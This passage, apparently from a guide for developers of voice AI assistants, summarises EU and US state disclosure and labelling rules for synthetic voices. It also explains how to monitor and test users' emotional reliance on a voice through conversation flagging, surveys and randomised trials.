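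The separate duty to mark synthetic audio so that machines can detect it also began on 2 August for new systems. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives systems that were on the market before August until 2 December. OpenAI released GPT-Live on 8 July, so it added its watermark months before that deadline. The guidelines exempt some short-lived, real-time sessions from the marking duty, and a developer should check whether this covers live calls. Even if it does, the developer must still tell callers that they are talking to a machine.

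A voluntary code, described in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), offers companies one way to show that they comply. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* reports that the code calls for a plain spoken disclaimer in audio content, repeated in longer formats. This is most relevant to published recordings, such as a deepfake in a podcast, where listeners may start at different points.

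In the United States, the duties most relevant to emotional dependence come from state laws. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and, as enacted, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think it was human. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break. Both laws are aimed at companions rather than every voice assistant. Developers should check for amendments before relying on these summaries.

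### What to monitor over weeks

OpenAI says it is monitoring emotional reliance on GPT-Live after launch. The model scored relatively low in this area in the company's own safety tests. An earlier OpenAI study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), shows how such monitoring can work. The researchers had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about conversations, such as whether the user seemed lonely or the assistant had used a pet name, so no person had to read the conversations.

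In a sample of 398,707 conversations, most of these signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. Users choose speech for different purposes, so this difference doesn't show that voice makes people emotional. The pattern did not hold in the randomised trial, where people couldn't choose between voice and text. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average over all users could show no problem even if the heaviest users were getting worse.

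Long calls can distort the count. If the program wrongly flags 1% of messages and one flag is enough to mark a conversation, it will mark about 10% of ten-message conversations and 45% of sixty-message ones. Phang and colleagues adjusted for this bias in a separate analysis. A developer can reduce the bias by counting flags per message or by comparing conversations of similar length. Programs that read transcripts also miss distress audible only in the voice.

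With users' consent, the developer should combine these counts with a short survey before the first week and again after four, eight and twelve weeks. The survey should ask about loneliness, time with other people, distress when the assistant is unavailable, and failed attempts to use it less. Following Shi and colleagues, it should also ask whether the user would rather discuss a personal problem with a person or an AI. Right after the first call, the developer should use one more question to check whether the caller understood that the voice was artificial.

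If heavy users are lonelier, the developer has reason to offer them help but not yet to change the voice. To find out whether the voice is responsible, the developer has to assign voices at random to new users who agree to take part. Any separate analysis of heavy users should define them by how much they used the assistant before the test, for example in text. If it defines them by minutes of use during the test, and one voice makes people talk longer, heavy users assigned to different voices will no longer be comparable.

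It takes about 1,570 people per voice to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, the size of the effect on loneliness in the two-week break from AI. If scores before and after correlate at 0.8, about 565 per voice are enough. To get the same precision for the heaviest tenth of users, a developer has to recruit ten times as many people, so a small company may need to pool its results with others.

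The developer should decide in advance how large an increase in dependence or drop in human contact would be unacceptable. The developer should withdraw any voice that exceeds that limit in a randomised comparison, even if users like it and talk to it longer. Some problems justify a change sooner. If many callers still believe they are talking to a person after hearing the notice, the developer should make the notice clearer and, if that fails, make the voice less human. If listeners regularly hear anger in a voice meant to sound calm, the developer can change it without waiting twelve weeks.

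Changing a voice can upset people. In surveys by Phang and colleagues, both ordinary and heavy users reported some sensitivity to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress. Unless the old voice is doing serious harm, the developer should announce the change, let existing users hear the new voice first, and keep the old one available for a few weeks. The developer should also keep surveying users throughout the change, since those most upset at losing the old voice may be the ones who had come to depend on it.
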